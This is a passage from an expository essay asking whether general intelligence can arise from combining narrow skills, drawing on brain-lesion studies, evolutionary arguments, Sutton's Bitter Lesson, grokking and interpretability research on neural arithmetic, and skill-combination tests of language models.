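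Patients with more damage to the multiple-demand network had lost more fluid intelligence, with a correlation of −0.30. For damage to the language network, the correlation was 0.04, practically zero. When patients had to name as many words as they could beginning with a given letter, damage to the language network predicted worse performance, but damage to the multiple-demand network didn't.

This counts against the idea that language joins an adult's abilities together, although perhaps less strongly than it seems. Woolgar and colleagues excluded people with obvious language disorders, whose results would have tested the idea best, and they accept that language may matter during childhood development. A correlation of −0.30 also means that damage to the multiple-demand network accounted for only about 9% of the differences in how much the patients had lost.

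A larger study, *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* (Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues, 2022), didn't find the same effect. It tested 227 patients and 165 healthy people on 12 visual puzzles. The healthy group solved 8.7 on average, compared with 8.1 for patients with damage outside the frontal lobes and 6.5 for those with damage to the right frontal lobe. But among the 176 patients with brain scans, those with damage to the multiple-demand network did no worse than the others.

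Only 23 of those 176 patients had no damage to the network, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference. Cipolotti and colleagues measured the extent of the damage as the percentage of each injury that lay inside the network, so a tiny injury entirely inside it counted as worse than a huge one that was half inside. Woolgar and colleagues measured the volume instead. The two groups disagree about which regions matter, but both found that damage in some places harms people's ability to solve new problems much more than damage in others.

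That is hard to reconcile with any version of Thomson's theory that spreads the elements evenly through the brain, since an injury anywhere should then do similar harm. Thomson never said where the elements were, so this doesn't refute his theory, but the theory would have to place the most widely used elements mainly in the frontal lobes, which would make it much like process overlap theory.

### Knowing a rule and following it

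Frontal lobe injuries come close to removing whatever joins a person's abilities while leaving the abilities themselves. *Binet's Error* explains that Duncan was trying to work out why people with frontal damage often had normal IQs, even though many scientists regarded the frontal lobes as the seat of intelligence. He proposed that IQ tests measure acquired knowledge as well as fluid intelligence, and that these patients had kept their knowledge.

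Duncan also devised a task in which pairs of letters and digits flash past on a screen. People have to read out the letters on one side, ignore the digits, and change sides when they see a certain cue. Some people can read the letters, and they understand and remember the instructions, but they still fail to follow them. This is a familiar problem in patients with frontal damage. Similarly, the Berlin assistant could translate the chess club's house rule into any language but couldn't play by it.

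So in people, separate abilities don't seem to be enough without something that works across subjects to put them to use. This counts against the simplest version of the patchwork view, but patients with right frontal damage in Cipolotti's study still solved about three-quarters as many puzzles as healthy people. Injuries on one side of the brain leave much of the machinery intact, so they can't show how well the specialised parts would work on their own.

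More than one mechanism may also be involved in combining narrow abilities. *Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping* (2010), a study of 241 patients, linked *g* to frontal and parietal regions and to the connections between them. In *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions*, Smith, Pinasco and colleagues (2022) note that a loss of fluid intelligence explains why patients do badly on several standard tests of planning and control, but not why they struggle with a task closer to everyday life. What looks like one general mechanism could be a few processes, each too simple to be intelligent by itself, as Minsky thought.

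Even with a complete map of these processes, engineers wouldn't know whether a machine needs them too. The specialised regions of a brain develop together from before birth, while a chess engine and a translation program work together only if somebody connects them. Evolution produced the human arrangement without foresight, so the fact that it works is no evidence that somebody has to understand general intelligence before it can exist.

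## Can people build general intelligence without understanding what it is?

Evolution produced people before anyone had defined general intelligence, explained how a brain works or written down a procedure for making one, so none of these kinds of understanding can be strictly necessary. But engineers have much less time than evolution did, and they may need some understanding to make up for it.

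### Competence without comprehension

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the phrase "competence without comprehension" for abilities that don't require understanding what one is doing. Termites, for example, build tall, elaborate mounds although no termite has a plan of the whole. Dennett compared Darwin's discovery that elaborate structures like these need no designer with Alan Turing's discovery that a machine can do perfect arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is.

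The two discoveries differ in whether anyone understood the design. A calculator doesn't understand addition, but the engineers who designed it did. Nobody understood the mounds while natural selection was shaping the termites. Minsky's theory requires only that the parts of a mind understand nothing, as in the calculator. The patchwork view also requires that people can join the parts without understanding what they are building, and the only example of such a process is evolution.

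In *AI-GAs* (2019), the computer scientist Jeff Clune calls evolution an existence proof that a simple process can produce general intelligence. An existence proof shows that something can happen, but not how often it happens or what resources it requires.

It is hard to judge from our own case how often intelligence evolves, as Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom explain in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* Whether it evolves on one Earth-like planet in ten or only one in a billion billion, everyone who studies the history of their own planet will find that it evolved there, because nobody is around to study the others.

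In slides on the problem, Shulman looks at other animals, which are better evidence than our own evolution because people could have existed without clever octopuses. Octopuses, crows and elephants all became fairly intelligent after their lineages split from an ancestor that resembled a flatworm. Perhaps human-level intelligence is easy to evolve too. But the step from a crow or a chimpanzee to a person might be the hard one, or the flatworm-like ancestor might have had an unusually adaptable nervous system that evolves on very few planets.

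The computing power required is also discouraging. According to the Alignment Forum's *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI*, Shulman and Bostrom think it would take more than a century of Moore's law to match the computation done by the entire evolution of intelligence. If computing power doubles every two years, a century multiplies it by 2^50, or about a million billion. Engineers could presumably skip a lot, since most of what evolved had nothing to do with intelligence, and Clune expects shortcuts to save several orders of magnitude. But he also admits that nobody knows which features of evolution mattered, so engineers can't be sure what is safe to skip. And if human intelligence was a fluke, even matching the computation of Earth's evolution might not be enough, because that was only one lucky attempt.

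The evolution argument therefore refutes the claim that making general intelligence requires understanding it, but it gives much less support to the hope of making it this century.

### Building in less

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, instead of writing one that simulates an adult's. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and so would be easy to program. The experimenter would try one child machine after another and keep the better ones. Turing compared the experimenter's judgement to natural selection and expected it to work faster than evolution.

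Turing deliberately didn't require an understanding of what thinking is or of how a thinking machine works. He thought it would be absurd to settle what "think" means by surveying how people use the word, so he replaced the question with a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He also wanted to allow machines that work even though their builders, having used a largely experimental method, can't satisfactorily describe how. He did propose a way to build such a machine, which was to make one like a child's mind and educate it, but this rested partly on a guess that a child's brain is like a mostly blank notebook. If Russell is right that learning from a blank slate might explain only the first five minutes of a human life, the machine would need a good deal built in before its education began.

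Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks the history of AI favours researchers who build as little of their own knowledge as possible into their programs. *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) describes a speech recognition competition that DARPA, the US defence research agency, sponsored in the 1970s. Some entrants built in what they knew about words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. They lost to entrants whose statistical models used less of this knowledge and more computation. Sutton describes the same pattern in chess, Go and computer vision, where programs that relied on massive search or learning beat programs that relied on researchers' knowledge.

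Sutton's explanation is that computing keeps getting cheaper. Suppose expert knowledge improves a chess program as much as a computer ten times faster would. If computers double in speed every two years, a program without that knowledge will catch up in less than seven years. The experts could keep their lead by running their own program on the faster computer too, but Sutton says that built-in knowledge tends to complicate a program in ways that make it harder to use more computing.

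Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, and that people should build in only the methods that can discover those contents, mainly search and learning. This counts against a patchwork like Cyc, which consisted largely of things people had already discovered. It partly supports Russell's view, since search and learning are domain-independent methods. But Sutton doesn't think anyone has to understand what the methods find, so he belongs at the bottom left of the table of four positions.

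His examples are all tasks with results that are easy to check. A program wins or loses the game, and a transcript matches what the speaker said or doesn't. The lesson is about getting better at something people can already measure. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts the lesson but asks which problems are similar enough to search and learning for it to apply, and what to do about the rest.

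The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton six days later in *A Better Lesson* (2019), arguing that the celebrated successes had all taken a lot of human ingenuity. Sutton's own account of vision partly supports Brooks, because Sutton acknowledges that modern networks build in convolution, LeCun's method of using the same weights at every position in an image. Someone had to recognise that an object's identity doesn't depend on where it appears in the image.

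### Letting an algorithm look for it

Clune wants to automate that kind of ingenuity too. He thinks most researchers implicitly plan to discover the building blocks of intelligence first and work out how to combine them later. His partial list of candidates has nearly sixty entries, including attention, memory and planning. Even 20 building blocks, each either used or left out, allow more than a million possible machines. The successful combinations Clune knew of in 2019 had about six to thirteen building blocks. His building blocks are mostly general methods, so his doubts apply to Russell's list of breakthroughs as well as to collections of finished skills.

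Clune's alternative is an algorithm that searches for the network's architecture, its way of learning and the environments it learns in. His group's program POET generates such environments, starting with a simulated robot and an easy obstacle course. Once the robot gets good enough, the program copies the course and changes it slightly, perhaps by widening a gap or making a tree stump taller. It keeps the new course only if it is neither too hard for all the robots so far nor too easy for any of them. A copy of the best robot then practises there, while the original carries on with the old course. Sometimes a robot gets stuck on its course, and one trained on another course replaces it and does far better. In this way, the program finds useful preparation that nobody planned.

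POET's courses contain only hills, gaps and stumps, so a robot can't learn chess on them. Clune argues that programs that learn by playing against themselves are limited in the same way, since no amount of virtual soccer, Go or *Dota* (a video game) will teach them to drive or write poetry. He therefore wants algorithms that can generate any environment and keep generating new ones. He expects that a general intelligence will eventually emerge as the solution to some of them.

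Clune thinks an algorithm of this kind would probably produce a complex machine whose workings are a mystery. He doesn't define general intelligence beyond saying that it means being roughly as smart as a human or smarter, and he thinks "we will know it when we see it". He also warns that the first scientist to succeed may not know until afterwards that she had found the right ingredients.

### The people who could not explain addition

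Yudkowsky thinks attempts to get around one's own ignorance usually fail, and he wrote the parable *Artificial Addition* (2007) to show why. In it, people have evolved the ability to count and add sheep but don't know how they do it. Their pocket calculators contain a huge table of sums that experts typed in one at a time, for numbers up to a hundred, so anyone who asks for two hundred plus two hundred gets an error message. There are specialised machines for numbers between twenty and thirty, but nobody has built an Artificial General Arithmetician, and the best experts think matching a twelve-year-old will take at least a century.

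People have many proposals for making a machine add, but nobody tries to find out what addition is. Some want to store enough sums to cover common sense, and expect real addition to appear after that. Others think nobody could type in that many, so the machine should learn sums by looking at apples, or learn to read and collect them from the Web. One person says addition has to evolve, as it did in nature, and another says it has to emerge from the bottom up. Another has calculated that computers will be powerful enough on April 27, 2031, between 4:00 and 4:30 in the morning. Some want to scan a brain, and others want to train a neural network that adds without anyone understanding how. One sceptic thinks the brain must use quantum physics.

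A table of every sum of two numbers from 0 to 100 has 10,201 entries, and one that goes up to 1,000 has just over a million. A child who learns the hundred sums of two single digits and the rule for carrying can add numbers of any length, column by column. Knowing that rule is different from having a table of separate sums, however large the table is.

Yudkowsky also makes the good point that the people in the parable can't tell a promising proposal from a silly one, because they lack the knowledge they would need to compare them. They can always truthfully say that nobody has proved their idea won't work.

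He supports the parable with a real case, reasoning about why a burglar alarm rang. Suppose burglaries and earthquakes each happen on one night in a thousand, and either will set off the alarm. If the alarm rings, the chance of a burglary is about one half. If the owner then learns that there was an earthquake, the chance drops back to one in a thousand. Researchers once had dozens of special logics to imitate this change of mind, and they kept patching them. Judea Pearl's Bayesian networks produce it automatically from probability theory, and they also dealt with much of the trouble in expert systems.

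Whether a machine can get the rule from a collection of facts depends on how people write the facts down and what the machine does with them, but the parable assumes it never can. In Yudkowsky's imaginary world, "twenty-seven" is a label with no internal structure, so a machine can't use the answer to 27 + 16 to work out 57 + 36. In ordinary digits, both sums begin with 7 + 6 and a carry. A machine that only plays back its table can't use this pattern, but one that searches for a short procedure to reproduce the table might. Small neural networks trained on individual sums have found general procedures for some kinds of arithmetic. The parable is fair to Cyc, whose builders expected a large enough store of facts to get learning started, but less fair to the man with the neural network.

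The parable also assumes that intelligence, like addition, has a short rule that someone could discover. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that nobody will find one for a system that does a broad range of human tasks, and Sutton denies that there is one for the contents of minds. Even if a short rule exists, the people in the story are a counterexample to its moral, because they can add and evolution gave them that ability without anyone understanding arithmetic. So the character who wants to copy nature is right that it can work, though it may take a very long time.

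### What "emergence" explains

In *The Futility of Emergence* (2007), Yudkowsky objects to offering "emergence" as an explanation, as the character who hopes that arithmetic will emerge does. Learning that intelligence is "an emergent phenomenon" doesn't help anyone predict anything new about minds. Yudkowsky has no objection to saying that one thing emerges from another if a specific model follows, as when physicists say that chemistry arises from interactions between atoms and can show how.

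Others think Yudkowsky goes too far. *Reply to The Futility of Emergence* argues that calling something emergent is informative, because it means the whole has a property its smaller parts lack. Knowing this keeps people from looking for intelligence in a single brain cell. A commenter on *Is Emergence Magic?* complains that Yudkowsky argued against confused people instead of the idea's leading proponents, and quotes an exchange in which a reader offered him superconductivity as a perfect example of emergence. Yudkowsky agreed, but said that non-superconductivity was emergent too. Carrying current without resistance is a property of the whole metal and not of its atoms, but so is carrying it with resistance, so the word "emergent" doesn't tell an engineer which metals superconduct.

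Anyone who says that general intelligence will emerge from joined specialists is in a similar position until they say which specialists and how they are joined. Tomašev and his colleagues do better, because they name routers, standard protocols and cheaper trade between agents as causes, and each of those could turn out not to matter. However, this is a criticism of the explanation, and an ability can appear in a machine whether or not anyone can explain it well. The hopeful builder may still succeed, though calling the process emergence gives him no reason to expect it.

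### How much of a definition is in the reward?

Yudkowsky compares building without understanding to shooting blindfolded at a distant target. But a blindfolded archer can improve if a friend who can see the target calls out how far each arrow lands from it. This suggests a middle position, that builders need no theory of intelligence but do need a signal that rewards it, and therefore some way to detect it.

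A combination lock shows how much such a signal can help. If a lock has four wheels and opens only when all of them are right, a thief may need 10,000 attempts. If each wheel clicks at the right digit, she needs at most 40, and she doesn't have to know the combination beforehand or understand the lock. But the clicks together reveal the whole combination, so the lock must have contained it.

In the same way, the information about what intelligence involves could come from the world rather than the builder. A language model's training text, for instance, contains the results of human thinking about nearly every subject. The builders chose text that broad. If they had trained the model only on chess games, they would have had no reason to expect it to translate letters. Choosing the text is a rough decision about what range of abilities the system should have, even if nobody thinks of it as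 a definition.

A complete definition of intelligence might be a poor guide to building it. Clune borrows an example from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who imagine trying to breed human-level intelligence from bacteria by selecting those that do best on IQ tests. The bacteria would all do equally badly, so the tests would give no guidance until something about as bright as a child had already appeared. A formal definition would have the same drawback if every early attempt scored zero. Rewarding progress on a measure can also lead people away from what they want to build. The microwave oven came out of work on radar, and Clune doubts that anyone would have invented it by rewarding engineers for devices that heated food a little faster each year.

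Natural selection produced human intelligence without any definition of intelligence. It favoured whatever survived and reproduced, and bacteria have done extremely well by that standard without becoming intelligent. Human intelligence appeared in one lineage out of millions. The less a selection criterion has to do with general intelligence, the more searching it probably takes to produce it.

Clune would like to use less computation than evolution did, so he adds to the training signal. He says he doesn't know the right way to reward the algorithm that generates environments. His most promising idea is to reward a new environment if agents trained elsewhere learn it faster than agents starting from scratch, provided the trained agents still have something to learn. But using what was learned on old tasks to learn a new one is a large part of what "general" means on a "can learn" definition.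 So although Clune doesn't define the finished intelligence, his proposed reward includes part of a definition.

The steam engine is often described as a case of practice beating theory, and it fits the middle position well. Thomas Newcomen had an engine pumping water out of a mine in 1712. Sadi Carnot didn't publish his theory of how much work heat can do until 1824, and physicists formulated the first and second laws of thermodynamics only around 1850. In between, the engineer John Smeaton got nearly twice as much work out of Newcomen's design by changing one dimension of a test engine at a time. Engineers did have some science to draw on. The engine relied on air pressure, which people had studied since the 1640s, though historians disagree about how much of that research Newcomen knew.

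Smeaton couldn't have explained what heat was, but he knew he wanted his engine to lift more water with each bushel of coal, and he could measure whether each change helped. The nearest equivalent measure for general intelligence would be the number of different tasks a machine can do, and a builder could raise that number for years by adding one narrow skill after another.

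## How can training on many separate examples produce a general procedure?

Small neural networks trained on separate sums sometimes learn a rule for adding, although Yudkowsky, in his parable about people who can't explain addition, assumes that a store of separate sums will never turn into one. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on part of a table of results, kept training them for far longer than seemed useful, and tested them on the missing entries.

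Most of the tables came from modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where five hours after 9 is 2. Power and colleagues at OpenAI used 97 hours instead of 12. Each number was a separate symbol, and nothing in the data indicated that 5 comes after 4, so filling in the gaps was like solving a Sudoku.

In the most dramatic run, a network trained on half of the division table. In fewer than 1,000 steps it got nearly all of those entries right, but it did no better than chance on the other half, and its score there hardly changed for the first 100,000 steps. Then that score began to climb, and after almost a million steps it was close to perfect. The researchers called this grokking.

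Grokking didn't always happen. With the formula *x*³ + *xy*² + *y*, the networks only memorised their examples, even when trained on 95% of the table. Yet they did learn a strange-looking mixture of two rules, dividing if the second number is odd and subtracting if it is even.

### Adding on a dial

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) shows what such a rule can look like inside a network. A small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learned to add on a clock with 113 hours. It trained on about 3,830 of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible sums, or 30%. It soon answered these correctly, and after about 10,000 passes through them it could also answer nearly all the rest.

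To see how it adds, imagine a dial with 113 marks and a pointer at 0. Adding 100 and 50 means turning the pointer through 100 marks and then another 50. The two turns are about 319 and 159 degrees, which add up to 478, or one full circle and 118 degrees. The pointer stops at mark 37, which is the right answer because 150 − 113 = 37.

A network has no pointer, but it can describe a position on a circle with two numbers, the cosine and the sine of the angle. If the first number corresponds to an angle *A* and the second to an angle *B*, two formulas from school trigonometry give the position after both turns:

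cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*

sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B*

The network then scores each of the 113 possible answers. An answer with angle *C* gets the score cos(*A* + *B* − *C*), which is 1 if *C* matches the total turn and lower if it doesn't.

With one dial, the answers next to the right one would score 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's score of 1. The network therefore combines five dials, on which adding 1 moves the pointer by 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 marks. Take an answer that is wrong by 8. On the first dial, this error moves the pointer 8 × 14 = 112 marks, one mark short of a full turn, so the answer scores 0.998. On the second, the pointer is almost opposite the right place, and the answer scores −0.99. If all five dials count equally, the right answer gets a total of 5 and the wrong one gets about 1.4.

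Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the network's output. Removing the five dials reduced performance to chance, while keeping them and removing nearly everything else cut the network's error by 70%. This is strong evidence for the account, because a wrong one would have been unlikely to predict which parts could be removed.

### Why the rule replaces the table

For the first 1,400 passes or so, the network only memorised. The dials developed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while the network's score on new sums barely moved. The score jumped only when the memorised answers faded, between 9,400 and 14,000 passes. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the delay occurs because the memorised part adds noise to the rule's answers, so the network can't score well on new sums until much of that noise has gone.

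Training replaces the table, which already gives perfect answers on every training example, mainly because of weight decay. This common setting shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if reducing the network's errors keeps pushing it back up. Memorising 3,830 unrelated sums takes a lot of weight, and each extra sum takes more. The five dials need the same amount for 3,830 sums as for 12,769. Once both methods give the right answers, weight decay favours the one that needs less.

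If this is right, networks with fewer examples should take longer to find the rule, because a short table is easy to keep. Power and colleagues found this on a task about rearranging five objects. When the training set was between 25% and 30% of the full table, each percentage point less data made the networks take 40–50% longer. At that rate, a network with 25% of the table needs five to eight times as long as one with 30%.

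Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, though. Nanda's networks never found the rule without weight decay or some similar pressure, but the division network that took nearly a million steps had no weight decay. Some researchers suspect that the usual training algorithms can have a similar effect by themselves. The long delay isn't essential either. In *Omnigrok* (2022), Liu, Michaud and Tegmark traced the delay to the size of the weights. They produced it in tasks with images, language and molecules, and removed it in arithmetic. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023), Miller, O'Neill and Bui found it in linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. They suggest that it may be possible in any method that searches for a solution by weighing error against complexity.

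### Neurons that vote

Later work has shown how the network's units, or neurons, produce the rule together. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler network with 512 neurons and a 23-hour clock. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of all the possible dials. During training, the dials within each neuron grow at different speeds, and the one with the best start eventually crowds out the others.

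None of these neurons can add. Each one gives some support to the right answer and some to wrong answers that depend on where the neuron sits on its dial. But the neurons are spread almost evenly round each dial, so most of their errors cancel out. The errors that remain give some support to twice the first number and twice the second. When the network adds 3 and 8, for instance, it strongly favours 11 but gives 6 and 16 each about half as much support.

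This is the kind of emergence that matters to the patchwork view, but one training process shaped all the neurons together and rewarded only their combined answer, so they weren't finished skills that somebody joined afterwards. The resulting procedure is also general in a very limited way, because it works for a clock with 113 hours but not for one with 114.

*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports similar waves in recurrent networks, which process their input one item at a time. But according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier studies found that different training settings could lead to quite different mechanisms for the same sums.

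### A bag of heuristics

Large language models also learn arithmetic from separate examples, but apparently without finding a single simple rule. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) tested four models, released between 2021 and 2024, on short problems such as "226 − 68 =" and looked for the neurons that mattered to the answer. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the neurons in each layer, were enough to get most problems right.

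Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the score of every number in that range. Suppose that for 226 − 68, a second neuron raises the scores of numbers that end in 8, and a third raises the scores of numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two patterns allow 158, 168 and 178, and of these only 158 leaves a remainder of 2. None of the three neurons could identify the right answer alone, but their combined scores do.

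Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". In Llama3-8B, the model they studied most closely, they assigned 91% of the important neurons to a recognisable pattern of this kind. When they switched off all the neurons with a given pattern, accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern fell from 95% to about 66% on average, and accuracy on other problems fell less. The model still solved many of the fitting problems because several other patterns also supported each answer.

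Both the modular addition network and the language model choose an answer by adding up support from many neurons. In the modular addition network, the neurons are arranged so that their errors cancel for every possible sum, while the patterns in a language model only tend to support the same answer. Llama3-8B's incorrect answers involved more neurons that should have helped than its correct answers did, but those neurons gave the right number too little support. Adding more rules of the same kind might therefore not help much.

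The bag of heuristics also showed no sign of being replaced by a general rule as training went on. In Pythia-6.9B, whose developers had published copies saved during training, the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic already relied mostly on these heuristics. More of the final model's heuristics appeared gradually after that.

This gives some support to Hanson's view that intelligence consists of many tools, since these are thousands of small tools that no engineer put there. But the experiment may understate how well language models can find rules. Llama3-8B treats every number up to 1,000 as a single symbol, so it can't add one column at a time, as schoolchildren do. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models that read separate digits might work differently. The models also had to answer without writing down any steps.

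### Predicting orbits without gravity

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to much else. The force between two bodies is proportional to each of their masses and falls with the square of the distance, so a planet twice as far from its sun is pulled with a quarter of the force.

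*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law. The researchers trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and it predicted orbits in new solar systems almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to estimate the force on each planet, and used a program to search for the formula that best described its estimates.

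They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all wrong. Three didn't include distance, which would mean gravity is just as strong at the edge of a solar system as next to its sun. The same search did recover Newton's law from a simple program that had the true positions, velocities and masses.

The force on a planet can't be worked out from its orbit alone, because the force depends on the planet's mass, which has almost no effect on the orbit. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by giving the network two correct forces for each test system, so it only had to work out the effect of distance.

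A similar experiment with the board game Othello suggests that such networks instead learn enough to predict what comes next. Networks trained to predict moves nearly always suggested legal ones. When the researchers trained them further to reconstruct the board, the networks often got some pieces wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. The original training had depended only on the next move, so a network could do well without keeping track of every piece.

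Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied to the orbit experiment in *From Kepler to Newton*, where they recovered Newton's forces from a transformer. Vafa's network had received each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated symbols, so it had to learn which positions were close together and only partly succeeded. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added small random errors during training so that the network would learn to recover from its own mistakes. With these changes, a network given the last 100 positions represented the shape of the ellipse very precisely and the force much less so. When it was given only the last two, the reverse was true.

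Two positions are enough to show how fast the planet is moving and in which direction. After moving three units to the right in one step, it would move another three in the next if nothing pulled on it. Gravity causes any departure from that, so a network given only two positions has to estimate the pull, while a network given 100 can simply continue the curve.

Continuing the curve also gave better long-range predictions. Training for accuracy alone would therefore have led away from Newton's law. The difference came from a choice by people who knew that the law needs only two positions. Liu and colleagues reply that they supplied only a general assumption, that what happens next depends on the recent past. That is fair, but they knew from Newton's physics how recent. Their problem was also easier, because all their suns had the same mass. Being able to read the force from inside a network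 also doesn't prove that the network uses it.

Vafa's network was also trained with weight decay, so a preference for small weights isn't enough to produce a general law. In modular addition, memorising fails on every new sum, while the dial method is more accurate and needs smaller weights. But an ellipse works as well for a new solar system as for one from the training data, so a network trained only to predict orbits doesn't need Newton's law.

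### Split and tangled knowledge

Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, think this sort of problem may be common. They suggest that ordinary training tends to produce fractured and entangled knowledge, whereas many researchers assume that a network's internal organisation improves as it gets bigger and better at its tasks. Knowledge is fractured if the network stores one idea as several disconnected pieces, as if someone had learned to add apples and to add coins without realising that these are the same operation. It is entangled if abilities that should be independent interfere with each other, as if practice with coins made that person worse with apples.

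*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) points out that both faults are largely invisible if we judge a network only on the kind of data it trained on. They would show up if someone changed the situation, for example by asking for the force instead of the next position.

This is still a hypothesis, and the modular addition network shows that training can produce a single mechanism that covers every case. But arithmetic in language models fits the hypothesis quite well. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the neurons important for each of the four basic operations were not important for the other three, even though subtraction is addition in reverse.

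Building narrow skills first and joining them later has another problem. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud et al., 2025) reports that a network sometimes can't learn a narrow skill unless it also trains on a broad range of others. This happens when skills build on one another. A pupil who can't multiply or subtract will get almost every long division wrong, and seeing only the correct answers won't tell her which step to fix. If she also practises multiplication and subtraction, she can make progress on each part. Broad training helps a network in the same way, by letting it learn the simpler skills that the harder one depends on.

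Michaud and colleagues used an artificial task designed to have skills that depend on each other, so it is unclear how often this happens with real skills. They also found that a skill can be hard to extract from a broadly trained network, because it often isn't confined to parts that one could keep while deleting the rest. If that is typical, some narrow competences are products of general training and would be much harder to build separately.

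### Sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On the patchwork view, general intelligence might then arrive without warning. But in 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the apparent jumps in ability were a "mirage" created by how researchers measured performance.

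Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, and mistakes are independent, it will solve 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of the problems. At 80% per step it will solve about 11%, and at 50% about one in a thousand. A series of models that improved from 50% to 80% to 95% per step would seem to have no ability, then a little, then quite a lot, even though their accuracy on each step rose gradually.

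The same calculation applies to the model that scored 8% on three-digit addition and its larger successor that scored 80%. If an answer has three digits and mistakes are independent, those scores correspond to per-digit accuracies of 43% and 93%. That increase is much smaller but still large, so strict scoring accounts for only part of the jump from 8% to 80%.

Some thresholds are real, however, and would remain under any scoring method. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. The problem is artificial, though, and nobody has proved a similar limit for most of the disputed abilities.

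Grokking gives some support to both sides. The network's error on new sums fell abruptly, even on a continuous measure, so the jump wasn't just caused by marking answers right or wrong. But the dials had been developing for thousands of passes before the fall. Nanda and colleagues could measure this steady progress only because they had already taken the finished network apart and knew which five dials to look for. They say they still can't predict when such a jump will happen. For a new ability in a large model, nobody would know in advance what to measure.

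A real jump in ability isn't necessarily a jump in intelligence. The modular addition network comes close to meeting Krakauer and colleagues' stricter standard for emergence, because a formula with five waves accounts for 95% of the variation in its outputs without tracking individual weights. But the network applies one idea to one problem, and they reserve the term "emergent intelligence" for something that can apply a few ideas to many problems. A mathematician who had invented the dials, for example, would soon notice that they also work for the days of the week.

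## Do skills trained one at a time carry over to tasks nobody trained?

The companies that build the largest language models train a model directly on each kind of work they care about, usually by reinforcement learning, rather than relying only on skills learned in one subject to spread to others. This tests something like the patchwork view inside a single network, where the skills share the same weights and nobody has to build a router.

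### A practice ground for each kind of work

In early 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers for a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI. They describe a growing trade in environments and tasks. An environment is a place where a model can act, such as a mock Airbnb website where it can click and type. A task is an instruction and a way to grade the result. For example, the model might have to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on certain dates, and a program checks its answer to decide the reward.

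The first tasks were in mathematics and coding, and the suppliers now expect a lot of growth in office tasks, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. A task usually costs between $200 and $2,000 to make. In September 2025 the news site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At those prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks.

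*Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* points out that hand-written test collections contain at most a few hundred tasks, far too few for training, and looks at ways to generate environments automatically. But even automatic generation can't cover everything people might ask for. Training on separate tasks can therefore lead to general intelligence only if models combine the skills they have practised, or if practice at one kind of work makes them better at others.

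### Combinations too numerous to have been seen

In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models can combine skills. They listed 101 language skills, such as metaphor and red herring (an irrelevant point that distracts from the question), and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and duelling. They then picked a topic and a few skills at random and asked a model to write a few sentences on the topic using all the skills. When asked to write about duelling using four skills, including self-serving bias and everyday physics, GPT-4 wrote as a duellist who claimed that victory was as certain as an object falling to the ground, and that only an uneven battlefield could lead to defeat.

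Adding one skill to a list of 100 raises the number of possible sets of five from about 75 million to about 79 million. Pairing each of those 79 million sets with each of 100 topics gives nearly 8 billion possible requests. Most of the models had trouble combining even three skills, but GPT-4 did reasonably well with five. Yu and colleagues estimated, from how rarely the skills and topics occur in ordinary text, that at least a third of GPT-4's correct five-skill answers used combinations that were not in its training text. They estimated that more than half did with six skills.

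This is good evidence that a model can combine skills in new ways, although GPT-4 did much of the grading, including of its own answers. But GPT-4's training text was already full of smaller combinations of skills, such as metaphors in arguments and physics in jokes, so Skill-Mix can't show what happens when a model learns each skill separately.

### Learning to combine

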